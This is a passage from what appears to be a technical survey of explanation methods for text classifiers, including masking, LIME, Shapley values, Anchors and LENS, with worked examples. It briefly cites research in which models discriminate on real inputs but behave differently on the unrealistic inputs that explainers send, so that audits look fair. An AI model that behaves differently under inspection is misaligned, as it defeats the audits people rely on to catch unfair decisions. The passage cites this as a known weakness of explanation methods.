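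In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) ran a more direct test by masking every word in a text, which leaves only its length. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as always choosing the most common class, but RoBERTa classifiers with ordinary training did worse. Their outputs for fully masked texts were therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring each word's effect.

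It is less obvious why this matters for an explanation. Hase and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Hooker and colleagues that, when performance falls after removal, nobody can tell whether the loss of information or the strangeness of the input caused it. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak for a single trained model, because the change in the words clearly caused the change in the output, and a model for which the altered text was normal would be a different model.

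Their own objection is that such explanations depend on things nobody expects them to describe. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, so each attribution is f(word) − f(mask). The training data never contained the mask, so f(mask) depends largely on the starting weights and other details of training. If f(mask) is 0.5 in one run and 0.9 in another, a word with an output of 0.95 in both gets an attribution of 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The explanations can therefore be very different even if the two classifiers agree on every word in the dictionary.

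f(mask) is a fact about the model, but it concerns an input that the classifier will never receive in use. People who read that a word is important expect to learn what the classifier does with that word, not how its weights were randomly initialized.

### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

The most direct remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each text to its training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, it improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words. They did not train models on texts with language-model replacements because that would have taken too much computation.

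Training on incomplete texts also changed how well explanations scored. Hase and colleagues searched at random for sets of 5% to 50% of the words that preserved the classifier's confidence in its prediction. On SNLI, the best sets they found for the ordinary classifier made it 1.5 points more confident on average than the full text did. The best sets for the classifier trained on incomplete texts made it 15.4 points less confident. The ordinary classifier looks easier to explain by this score, probably only because its confidence on fragments is so easy to raise.

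The effect isn't uniform, since on four collections of longer documents, classifiers trained either way were more confident on the best fragments than on the full text. A fragment may leave out evidence against the prediction, so high confidence on a few words does not prove that they are off-distribution.

Madsen and colleagues extended the idea by masking half the texts in each training batch, each at its own rate between 0% and 100%, and leaving the other half complete. On 16 classification tasks, they report no loss of performance on complete texts, although training took about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two artificial reasoning tasks. On fully masked texts, the classifiers did about as well as always choosing the most common class.

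A statistical test then compared the network's internal activations for masked test texts with those for validation texts. Masked texts consistently passed only after the new training. Since the validation texts for these classifiers had gone through the same random masking, the test checks whether deliberately chosen masks look like random ones. A pass is reassuring but doesn't prove that a text is in distribution, because the test can only reject that claim.

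With such a classifier, one can test an attribution by masking the words that the attribution ranks as most important and comparing the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words. On film reviews, masking one word at a time and measuring the effect scored 51.6, where zero means no better than random. A simple gradient method scored 12.2 and another gradient method −3.7. On one of the artificial reasoning tasks, however, the best gradient method did as well as one-at-a-time masking, at about 40. Methods that use masking also have an advantage in this test, because the test itself uses masking. Madsen and colleagues could not show directly that the new training makes explanations more faithful, because the test is not valid on classifiers without that training.

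The remedy partly brings back conditional replacement. Covert and colleagues prove that if a model minimises its loss on randomly incomplete inputs, its output for each one is the average of its outputs for complete inputs, conditional on the visible parts. In the Los Angeles example, such a classifier would output 1 for a text with only "Angeles" visible, so the word would get a share of the credit. That credit would now reflect the model's behaviour, because the model does use "Angeles" when "Los" is missing. But the model could still ignore "Angeles" in every complete text, so the explanation could mislead a user who cares only about complete texts.

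Training on masks is also not model-agnostic. It suits an organisation that can retrain the classifier and use the new version, but not an outsider with only query access. The outsider could instead train a second model to predict the classifier's outputs from incomplete texts, which also approximates conditional replacement. However, the second model may not reflect what the first one does, a concern Hase and colleagues raise about a similar proposal.

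BERT and RoBERTa are several generations old, and the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current language models. Madsen and colleagues note that their training method does not directly extend to models that generate text word by word, as today's chat systems do. For those models, they suggest stating in the prompt that some of the text may be redacted. This is much less work than retraining, but researchers would need to check separately how the model responds to redacted text.

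### Sampling realistic neighbours

The other remedy is to keep the classifier unchanged and look for better perturbations. In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) object to dropping words because doing so treats words as independent and produces incomplete texts. They add that dropping words from a text of only a few words yields too few distinct variants to fit a surrogate well.

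Their first method, XPROA, uses an autoencoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers and turns such lists back into text. It works as follows:

1. Encode the text to be explained, and find the nearest texts in a collection that the classifier puts in the opposite class.
2. Generate new texts by decoding points that lie between pairs of these opposite-class texts.
3. Take the new texts that the classifier still puts in the opposite class, and decode points between each of them and the original.
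4. Repeat from the closest opposite-class texts found so far, until no closer ones turn up or a limit is reached.
5. Keep an equal number of the nearest texts from each class, and fit a surrogate to the classifier's outputs for them.

The search concentrates on the area where the classification changes. It works only if the autoencoder can reproduce the original text and gives similar texts similar numbers. Cai and colleagues chose their autoencoder for these two properties and criticise an earlier method, XSPELLS, for using one that lacks them.

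A surrogate fitted to realistic neighbours measures something somewhat different from v(S). The neighbours can contain words that were never in the original, and several words may change at once, so they need not correspond to removing a particular set S. The surrogate describes how the classifier distinguishes similar texts, which helps in finding what would change a decision. It is less suited to finding how much one word contributed, because the effects of words that usually change together are hard to separate.

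Users must also trust a second neural network, the autoencoder. If it never produces a certain kind of sentence, the surrogate can't show how the classifier treats that kind. Cai and colleagues found that XPROA's explanations depended strongly on the autoencoder, so they proposed a second method, XPROB. It edits existing texts step by step and uses the frequencies of short word sequences to choose the edits. Users can inspect these frequencies directly, and Cai and colleagues report results competitive with XPROA's. Both methods need a collection of texts from the same field as the text being explained, which is easy to find for film reviews but may not exist for more specialised material.

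## Weights on words from LIME and Shapley values

Once the classifier has scored the altered texts, a method has to condense the scores into something short. LIME and Shapley values do this by giving each word one number. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that both use a surrogate of the same form,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M,

where M is the number of units, z′ᵢ is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is the unit's weight. In a surrogate of this form, removing a word always changes the output by the same amount, whichever other words are present. Real classifiers rarely behave like this, so every such method has to compromise, and the methods differ mainly in which altered texts they try hardest to fit.

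### LIME for text, step by step

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the procedure with the default settings of October 2020:

1. List the d distinct words of the text. A repeated word counts once, so deleting "good" deletes every "good".
2. Make 5,000 copies. For each copy, draw a number s between 1 and d, all equally likely, and delete s of the words at random.
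3. Query the classifier on each copy and record the probability y.
4. Give each copy a weight π that falls as it loses more words. If t is the share of distinct words deleted, π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), where the kernel width ν is 0.25.
5. Find the φ's that minimise the sum of π(y − g(z′))² over all copies, plus a small penalty on large φ's. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the penalty hardly matters.
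6. Show the user only the most important words.

For a text of ten distinct words, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.98, a copy missing five has 0.50, and a copy with a single word left has 0.02. The fit therefore depends mostly on copies that are close to the original.

Programs differ in how they choose which words to include in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues chose a fixed number of words with the lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fitted the weights again for those words alone. According to LIME's current documentation, the program by default adds words one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise fits all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, sets the number of words to ten by default. A word missing from the list may still have had some effect.

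Mardaoui and Garreau found that changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a word's weight, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. In one example, using the same classifier and text, "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it at widths above 0.2.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

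where the sum runs over all sets S of the other units, and v(S) is the average output when the method keeps only the units in S. The second bracket is the change in output when unit i joins S. The first bracket is the share of the M! possible orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The formula thus averages the effect of adding the word over all the orders in which one could build up the text.

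Lundberg and Lee list three properties that weights should have. Local accuracy means that φ₀ and the weights add up to the output f(x). Missingness means that a unit absent from the input gets no weight. Consistency means that if a second model responds to a unit at least as strongly as the first does, whatever other units are present, the unit's weight is no lower for the second model. They prove that, for a given way of removing units, only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof applies only to surrogates that add up separate weights, and it doesn't show that any such surrogate describes the classifier well.

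An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^M sets. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic estimate, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It queries the classifier on a sample of sets and fits g by weighted least squares, without a penalty, giving a set of k units the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set. In practice, the program forces g to match the classifier exactly on those two and fits the rest. With all sets included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. With a sample it returns an estimate, and Lundberg and Lee found that estimating all the weights together in this way takes fewer queries than estimating each one separately.

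For a text of ten words, the Shapley weight is 0.1 for a copy with one word left or one word missing, and about 0.0014 for a copy with five words. LIME gives almost no weight to the copy with one word left. Shapley values therefore depend much more than LIME does on how the classifier treats tiny fragments, which are the copies least like its training texts.

### "Not bad" worked through

Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. It gives "not" alone 0.3, "bad" alone 0.1, and the empty text 0.4.

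The words can be added in only two orders. Adding "not" first changes the output from 0.4 to 0.3, a change of −0.1. Adding it second changes the output from 0.1 to 0.7, a change of 0.6. The average of the two changes is 0.25. For "bad" the changes are −0.3 and 0.4, which average 0.05. The two averages add up to 0.3, the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text.

KernelSHAP gets the same result by regression. It fixes φ₀ at 0.4 and the sum of the two weights at 0.3. Fitting the single-word texts exactly would require weights of −0.1 and −0.3, which add up to −0.4. That is 0.7 too low, and since the two texts count equally, the regression adds 0.35 to each weight.

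Now fit a linear surrogate to the four texts with equal weights and no constraints. The weight of a word is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and for "bad" it is 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. The weights are the same as the Shapley values, but the constant is 0.225 instead of 0.4, so the two surrogates make different predictions:

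| Text | Classifier | Equally weighted fit | Surrogate with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.40 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.65 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.70 |

The equally weighted fit is wrong by 0.175 on every text. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in the outputs that it reproduces, is 1 − 0.1225/0.1875, or about 0.35. The surrogate with Shapley values is exact on the two texts it has to match and wrong by 0.35 on the other two. Its squared errors add up to 0.245, which is worse than the 0.1875 from predicting the average output, 0.375, for every text.

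Both surrogates omit the interaction between the words. If the words' separate effects added up, "not bad" would score 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. It actually scores 0.7, so the interaction is 0.7, larger than any other effect in the example.

"Not" and "bad" each lower the score on their own, and "bad" lowers it more. But a reader who sees weights of 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad" would probably conclude that the classifier treats "not" as a favourable word and almost ignores "bad". Removing "bad" would lower the score by 0.4 and removing "not" would lower it by 0.6, while the reader would expect drops of 0.05 and 0.25.

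Weighting every copy equally simplifies LIME. LIME's default sampling always deletes at least one word, so the full phrase would enter the fit only once, as the original, and each empty copy would have a weight of about 0.0003. The agreement with Shapley values also doesn't generally hold for more than two words. Of the two invented classifiers for a ten-word text, one needs at least eight of the words and the other needs all ten. Shapley values don't distinguish them, since each word gets 0.1 in both cases. An equally weighted fit to all 1,024 copies does, giving each word about 0.07 for the first classifier and about 0.002 for the second.

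Users should be wary of an explanation with an R-squared of 0.35. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit on the perturbations and reporting it with the explanation. LIME's program returns an R-squared, but someone who sees only a list of coloured words will not know that it is low.

One can repair the example by adding a variable for the pair:

g = 0.4 − 0.1·(not) − 0.3·(bad) + 0.7·(not and bad).

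This matches all four texts exactly. ELI5, another program with a version of LIME, uses pairs of neighbouring words as well as single words by default, so it could give "not bad" its own weight. According to its documentation, a surrogate without word positions may be too weak for a classifier that counts a word only at the beginning of a document. Adding positions can fix this, but the result is noisier and may need more samples. A text of thirty words has 435 pairs, so for longer texts a method has to search for the interactions that matter.

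The weights also apply to only one text. "Bad" gets a small positive weight here and would surely get a negative one in "a bad film". Ribeiro and colleagues list this as a general difficulty, because a flexible model can use the same word differently depending on the other words in the text.

### What LIME's weights converge to

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to classifiers whose rules are known. Mardaoui and Garreau did this mathematically for LIME on text. They assume the classifier receives a TF-IDF description of the text, a list with one number for each word in the dictionary. The number is high if the word is frequent in this text and rare in the collection, and the list is scaled to a length of 1.

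They first prove that LIME's weights converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. The guarantee is weak because the number of copies it requires grows, ignoring constants, with d⁹ × e^(10/ν²), which is more than 10⁸⁰ for d = 30 distinct words and the default width ν. That number is sufficient, but far fewer copies may be enough. When they ran LIME 100 times on each of several examples, with 5,000 copies per run, the weights were close to the theoretical values.

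If a linear model multiplies the TF-IDF value tⱼ of each word j by a coefficient λⱼ and adds up the products, LIME's weight for word j is approximately 1.36 × λⱼ × tⱼ. The weight is therefore roughly proportional to the word's contribution to the model's output. The factor is greater than 1 because deleting some words increases the scaled values of those that remain. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel and a text in which no word dominates, but the formula also matched well in a test at the default kernel width on a text of 29 distinct words.

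The other case is a small decision tree that checks whether certain words are present. The example tree outputs 1 if a text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these words large weights and the others weights near zero, as one would hope. Words nearer the root of the tree, where the checking starts, get larger weights.

Their formulas give the weights when the text is long and the kernel is very wide. If a rule requires p particular words at once, each word gets a weight of about 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), which is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for a pair, and 0.3 for three words. LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sums of its weights for each model, so the tree's weights can be calculated from those of its parts. "Food" gets 0.7, while "about" and "everything" get 0.2 each.

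These weights show which words matter but not the rule that combines them. In a text with all three words, deleting only "about" changes nothing, because "food" is enough. The 0.2 weight for "about" comes from copies of the text without "food". The weights don't show that "about" and "everything" work only together.

This reassurance doesn't extend to transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. A transformer interprets each word using the words around it. TF-IDF discards word order, so the theorems don't cover a classifier that depends on that order. Mardaoui and Garreau claim meaningful weights only for the simple models and leave other models to future work.

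For a transformer, the main difficulty is probably interpreting LIME's word weights rather than getting them to converge. The regression uses only the classifier's outputs for the copies, so the weights should also settle on some average as the number of copies grows. On the copies of one text, any classifier can be written as a sum of terms, each requiring certain words to be present. A small tree has a few such terms, but a transformer may have an enormous number, some positive and some negative, and LIME adds up their shares for each word.

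The "not bad" classifier has terms of −0.1 for "not", −0.3 for "bad", and 0.7 for the pair. If the phrase appears in a long text whose other words the classifier ignores, the formula with a wide kernel gives "not" a weight of −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.25 and "bad" a weight of −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.05. The reader would draw the wrong conclusions from these weights even though LIME would behave as the theory predicts. A transformer may also handle broken sentences oddly, whereas the simple tree applies the same rule to any list of words.

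### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) gives a more general result about what can be inferred from such weights. It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's attribution is what it would be for its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's gradients.

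The user sees the attribution of one variable and wants to know how the model behaves when that variable changes a little. For example, would raising an applicant's income raise or lower the score? The user may apply any decision rule to the attributions, including a random one. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of recognising one behaviour, over all models that have it, and its specificity is the corresponding probability for the other behaviour. The theorem says that

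specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the same answer gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination.

An example with one variable shows why. Suppose two loan models use only income, and both give an applicant a score of 0.6 and have an average score of 0.4 over all applicants. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.2 for income in both. But near this applicant's income, one model's score can rise with income while the other's falls, as long as the scores for other applicants keep both averages at 0.4. The proof generalises this by constructing a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution, adjusting the model's outputs elsewhere to fit.

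The theorem needs two conditions. First, the variable must be able to take a range of values around its current one, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions do reveal the local behaviour.

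Under these conditions, a positive attribution doesn't guarantee that increasing the variable raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it. Using a smaller neighbourhood doesn't help, because the attribution still depends on the model's behaviour far from the input. However, this is a worst-case result, and a method could still be right about most models that people actually train.

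Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions showed if a variable raises or lowers the output, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, smoothed gradients, and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on images. The image test treated every pixel as a separate variable, which few people would do when explaining a picture. The version of LIME tested added random noise to numbers, so its results are weak evidence about methods that delete words.

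The theorem still allows for methods that use more knowledge of the model or its training, or that ask only about an infinitesimal change, for which the gradient is reliable. One could also query the model directly. For a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues show that random queries near the input detect a dependence with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. In their example with ten variables, about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90% without false alarms. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of variables.

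The theorem doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent, because it requires variables that can take more than a few values, but the same problem is easy to reproduce with words. A second classifier could also give "not bad" 0.7 and the empty text 0.4, but give "not" alone 1.0 and "bad" alone 0.8. The Shapley values are again 0.25 and 0.05. Yet deleting either word from "not bad" lowers the first classifier's score and raises the second's.

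This case also requires far fewer queries than the continuous one. Two queries, one for each deletion, are enough to tell these classifiers apart. For a text of thirty words, thirty queries show the effect of deleting each word on its own. They don't reveal interactions between words, but they do measure what many readers wrongly think a Shapley value measures.

### Objections to Shapley values and the replies

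Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, had already argued that the game-theory formula suits few of the purposes people use it for. They describe the choice between marginal and conditional replacement as a catch-22. Marginal replacement relies on unrealistic inputs, which someone can exploit. They cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic records but behave differently on the unrealistic ones KernelSHAP submits, so the explanations look fair.

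Conditional replacement makes the result depend on how many redundant variables the user lists. Suppose "Posting" and "Host" always occur together in a collection of messages. Knowing that "Re" is present raises the expected output by 0.2, as does knowing that "Posting" is present, and knowing both raises it by 0.8. If the user lists only "Re" and "Posting", each gets 0.4. If the user adds "Host", which brings no new information, "Re" gets 0.47 and the other two get 0.17 each. "Re" now looks almost three times as important as "Posting", although the classifier hasn't changed.

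Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values as a remedy. These average only over some of the orders, for example those in which causes come before their effects. If "Host" were known to be a consequence of "Posting", "Host" would get zero and the other two words would keep their 0.4. Kumar and colleagues reply that the result then depends heavily on what the user already knows about the causes. This is a serious limitation for text, because it is often unclear what it would mean for one word to cause another.

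Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the replacement according to the purpose of the explanation. Choosing this way helps the user decide which drawback to accept, but it doesn't remove either one.

Some objections apply to both kinds of replacement. The uniqueness of Shapley values depends partly on the additivity axiom, under which the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "mathematically convenient". The axiom suits models that add up separate effects, but the resulting Shapley values can be uninformative about other models. For example, suppose a model multiplies two independent variables, both with an average of zero. When the variables are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each variable gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to the smaller variable doubles the output, while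 adding it to the larger one raises the output by 1%.

One could defend the equal split, since the expected output is zero if either value is unknown. On this view, a Shapley value correctly divides credit, and it is a mistake to read it as the effect of a change. Kumar and colleagues reply, in effect, that people usually want to know about changes. In another of their examples, a model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and x gets an attribution of 2. Any change to x would lower the score, even though such a large positive attribution suggests that a higher x would be better.

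People tend to want to know why one thing happened rather than another, while Shapley values usually explain why the output differs from the average, which may not be the output for any actual case. Merrick and Taly let the user choose the cases for comparison, so the values can explain why one applicant got a different score from a chosen group of applicants. This makes the comparison clearer, but each value still averages over many partial changes and doesn't correspond to any single action the applicant could take.

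Later criticism compares Shapley values with rules that guarantee a prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a variable relevant if it appears in at least one such rule with no unnecessary conditions. Even exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant variable and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant variables can rank above relevant ones for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables.

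A word can be irrelevant to a prediction under one definition and still have a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "superb" or doesn't contain "dull", and 0 otherwise. The review contains both words, and when the method leaves a word out, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether the word is present. "Superb" guarantees the prediction by itself and "dull" never helps guarantee it, so "dull" is irrelevant if relevance means helping to guarantee the prediction. However, the Shapley value of "dull" is −1/8, and that of "superb" is 3/8.

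"Dull" does count against the review whenever "superb" is missing, so its negative value isn't simply an error. It helps someone who wants to know which words count for or against the review. But a list of weights doesn't show that "superb" alone was enough to produce the prediction, so someone who wants to know what was enough needs to see that word on its own.

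## Sets of words that suffice for a prediction

Some methods explain a prediction by naming a set of words that is enough to produce it, such as "superb" in the review that also contains "dull". Readers can test this more easily than a weight, because they can keep the named words, change the others, and see whether the prediction stays the same. Here the prediction is a class rather than a probability, so someone has to choose a cut-off, such as calling a text positive if its predicted probability of being positive is at least 0.5, and f(x) now stands for the class.

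### Anchors

LIME's weights don't show which other texts they apply to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, illustrate this with two predictions by a sentiment network. After seeing the weights for a sentence with "not bad", a reader might expect "not" to count as favourable in a sentence with "not good", where it doesn't. Their alternative is a rule called an anchor, which in this example is that the network almost always predicts "positive" when "not" and "bad" are both present. The rule doesn't apply if either word is missing.

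An anchor A for a text x is a set of its words whose precision is at least a threshold τ, which they set to 0.95. The precision is

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z contains A ),

where z is a random perturbation of x. The coverage of A is the probability that a perturbation contains A when nothing forces it to. If several sets are precise enough, they prefer the one with the highest coverage, because it applies to more texts.

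With a cut-off of 0.5, the earlier "not bad" classifier calls only the full phrase positive. If each perturbation deletes each word with a probability of one half, the four texts are equally likely:

| Words that must stay | Possible texts | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 1/4 | 1 |
| "not" | "not", "not bad" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "bad" | "bad", "not bad" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | "not bad" | 1 | 1/4 |

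At a threshold of 0.95, the two words suffice only together. The other classifier has the same Shapley values, 0.25 and 0.05, but scores each word above 0.5, so either word suffices alone. Sufficient sets therefore distinguish these two classifiers even though their Shapley values are identical. However, sufficient sets don't show the size of the effect, since they would be the same if "not bad" scored 0.51 instead of 0.7.

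Real texts have too many sets to try, and the program can only estimate each set's precision from samples. It searches as follows:

1. Start with the empty set.
2. Extend each current candidate by one word, in every possible way.
3. Query the classifier on perturbations that contain each new candidate. An algorithm called KL-LUCB, which comes from research on finding the best of several gambling machines in few plays, directs further queries to the candidates that are hardest to rank.
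4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision, and record any that the program is confident has a precision above τ.
5. Repeat from step 2, dropping candidates with lower coverage than the best anchor so far, because adding words can't raise coverage.
6. When no candidates remain, return the recorded anchor with the highest coverage.

An anchor's precision should then be at least τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. The full text always qualifies because its precision is 1, but it is useless as an explanation.

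This guarantee covers only perturbations of the original text, so Anchors could return "never" and "fails" for both a positive and a negative sentence, as Liu and Zhang found. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely and suggested raising the threshold when they occur. A higher threshold wouldn't fix this conflict if the classifier always gives one label to perturbed copies of the first sentence that keep both words, and the opposite label to such copies of the second.

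Anchors are also less useful when the classifier is nearly undecided. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which a classifier assigns a man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needs nine of his twelve recorded attributes. The user learns little from it except that almost any change would alter the prediction. They say that LIME's weights may be preferable in such cases.

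Short anchors can be very informative. In one example, a network answered questions about a photograph of a dog. It answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was "What" alone. The network also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" A weight on "What" would hardly have shown that the rest of the question made so little difference.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether anchors help people predict a classifier's behaviour. They recruited 26 students with some training in machine learning and let them answer "I don't know". On the income data, after one explanation, students who saw an anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, compared with 68.3% for LIME, but they answered only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2%. For questions about one photograph, accuracy was 93.0% with anchors, 57.5% with LIME and 61.5% with no explanation.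 Students did about as well with LIME as with anchors on data about re-arrests after one explanation, and slightly better with LIME on the income data after two. They seem to have learned mainly when not to guess, which is valuable. The study didn't include sentiment classifiers or texts longer than a question.

### How the default program treats text

In the published method, Anchors replaces words with others of the same part of speech, preferring words with similar meanings. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found that, as of February 2023, the program by default instead gave each word outside the anchor a one-half probability of being replaced by a symbol for an unknown word. It also looked for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the highest coverage. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out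 that the two goals are equivalent with this sampling. Each word is kept half the time, so a set of k words has a coverage of (1/2)^k.

Lopardo and colleagues then worked out which anchors the method should give for classifiers with known rules. They assume that the program tries every set of words and computes each set's precision exactly, and that the classifier takes a TF-IDF representation of the text as input. Under these assumptions, an anchor never includes a word that the classifier ignores. The default program lacks this guarantee because it estimates the precisions from samples.

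Anchors can omit a word that the classifier requires if the text repeats that word often enough. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". Anchors replaces each occurrence of a word separately, whereas LIME removes all of them together, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) also notes. If the review contains "very" m times and the anchor is "good" alone, at least one "very" survives with probability 1 − (1/2)^m. For four occurrences this is 0.9375, just under the threshold of 0.95, so the anchor has to include "very". For five it is 0.969, and "good" alone is enough. In 100 runs of the default program on such reviews, "very" usually disappeared from the anchor at the fifth occurrence. The shorter anchor is correct about the perturbed reviews, but it is not the classifier's rule, which still requires "very".

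For a linear classifier, the theory predicts that Anchors adds words in order of their coefficient multiplied by their rarity in the collection until it reaches the threshold. Lopardo and colleagues compared this prediction with actual anchors for positive reviews. They measured overlap as the number of words shared by the predicted and actual anchors, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average overlap was 0.69 on restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp and 0.32 on IMDB film reviews. On texts with a predicted probability below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. The researchers attribute the difference to confident predictions having many equally short anchors, from which the program in effect picks at random.

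A similar pattern appeared in simple neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers when gradients were used in place of coefficients. The overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 on all positive reviews and generally higher on those classified with less confidence. These networks also received TF-IDF descriptions, so the results don't show how Anchors behaves on a network that uses word order.

The random choice can mislead a reader because the words outside an anchor may matter as much to the prediction as those inside it. For the invented classifier that needs any eight of a text's ten words, Anchors would return one of the 45 smallest sufficient sets. The reader would see eight highlighted words and probably conclude that the other two don't matter.

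### Sufficiency and necessity as two probabilities

Watson and colleagues designed their method, LENS, to list every smallest sufficient set. For a condition c on an altered text z, such as "contains both words", and a class y, they define

PS(c, y) = P( f(z) = y | c(z) = 1 ),

PN(c, y) = P( c(z) = 1 | f(z) = y ),

where c(z) = 1 means that z meets the condition. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the share of texts meeting the condition that the classifier puts in class y. The probability of necessity, PN, is the share of texts in class y that meet the condition.

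An anchor's precision is a probability of sufficiency (PS). If the classifier outputs 0 or 1, the value function v(S) behind Shapley values is also a PS. A word's Shapley value is then the average amount by which adding the word to a set of other words raises that set's PS. Watson and colleagues argue that showing the particular sets that reach a high PS is more useful than averaging over all sets.

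In the "not bad" table, the precision column gives the PS of each set. The PN is 1 in every row because the only positive text contains both words. So "not" and "bad" are each necessary for the positive prediction, but only the pair is sufficient.

PN becomes more useful when a classifier can reach the same class in several ways. Suppose the review is "superb, wonderful" and the classifier calls it positive if either word remains. Three of the four possible copies are positive, and two of these contain "superb". "Superb" alone therefore has a PS of 1 but a PN of 2/3. LENS reports a joint PN, the share of positive copies that contain at least one of the sets in its list. Listing "superb" and "wonderful" as separate sets gives a joint PN of 1. A low joint PN would mean that the classifier often reaches the class in ways the list doesn't cover.

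LENS lists only τ-minimal sets. A set is τ-minimal if its PS is at least the threshold τ and no lower-ranked set also reaches τ. The user chooses the ranking, and in the text experiment a set ranks below any larger set that contains it. In the last example, "superb" and "wonderful" are each minimal, so the pair isn't. Raising τ excludes more sets and so tends to lower the joint PN.

The method also needs a reference, for example a text made entirely of one filler word, that the classifier puts in the opposite class. It can then replace words in two directions:

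- From reference to input, it puts original words back into the filler text and looks for sets that restore the original prediction.
- From input to reference, it replaces words in the original text with filler and looks for sets whose replacement reverses the prediction.

When words in "not bad" are deleted rather than replaced with a filler, both words are needed to restore the positive prediction, but deleting either one reverses it. In everyday speech, a word whose removal reverses the prediction is "necessary". Watson and colleagues instead call its removal sufficient for the opposite class, and show that Judea Pearl's definition of a necessary cause is a special case of this kind of sufficiency. They use "necessity" only for PN.

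### Two sentences from film reviews

Watson and colleagues demonstrated LENS on their small film-review network, an LSTM, which processes words in sequence. The network reached 87.03% accuracy on IMDB reviews. They worked through two sentences of at most ten words, the first one that the network had misclassified and the second chosen at random.

| | "read book forget movie" | "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" |
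|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Positive (wrong) | Negative (correct) |
| Filler | "plate" | Unknown-word symbol |
| Smallest sets that restore the prediction | "read", "forget" and "movie" together | "choose" alone, or "even" alone |
| Single words whose replacement reverses it | "read", "forget", "movie" | "better", "choose", "paul", "even" |
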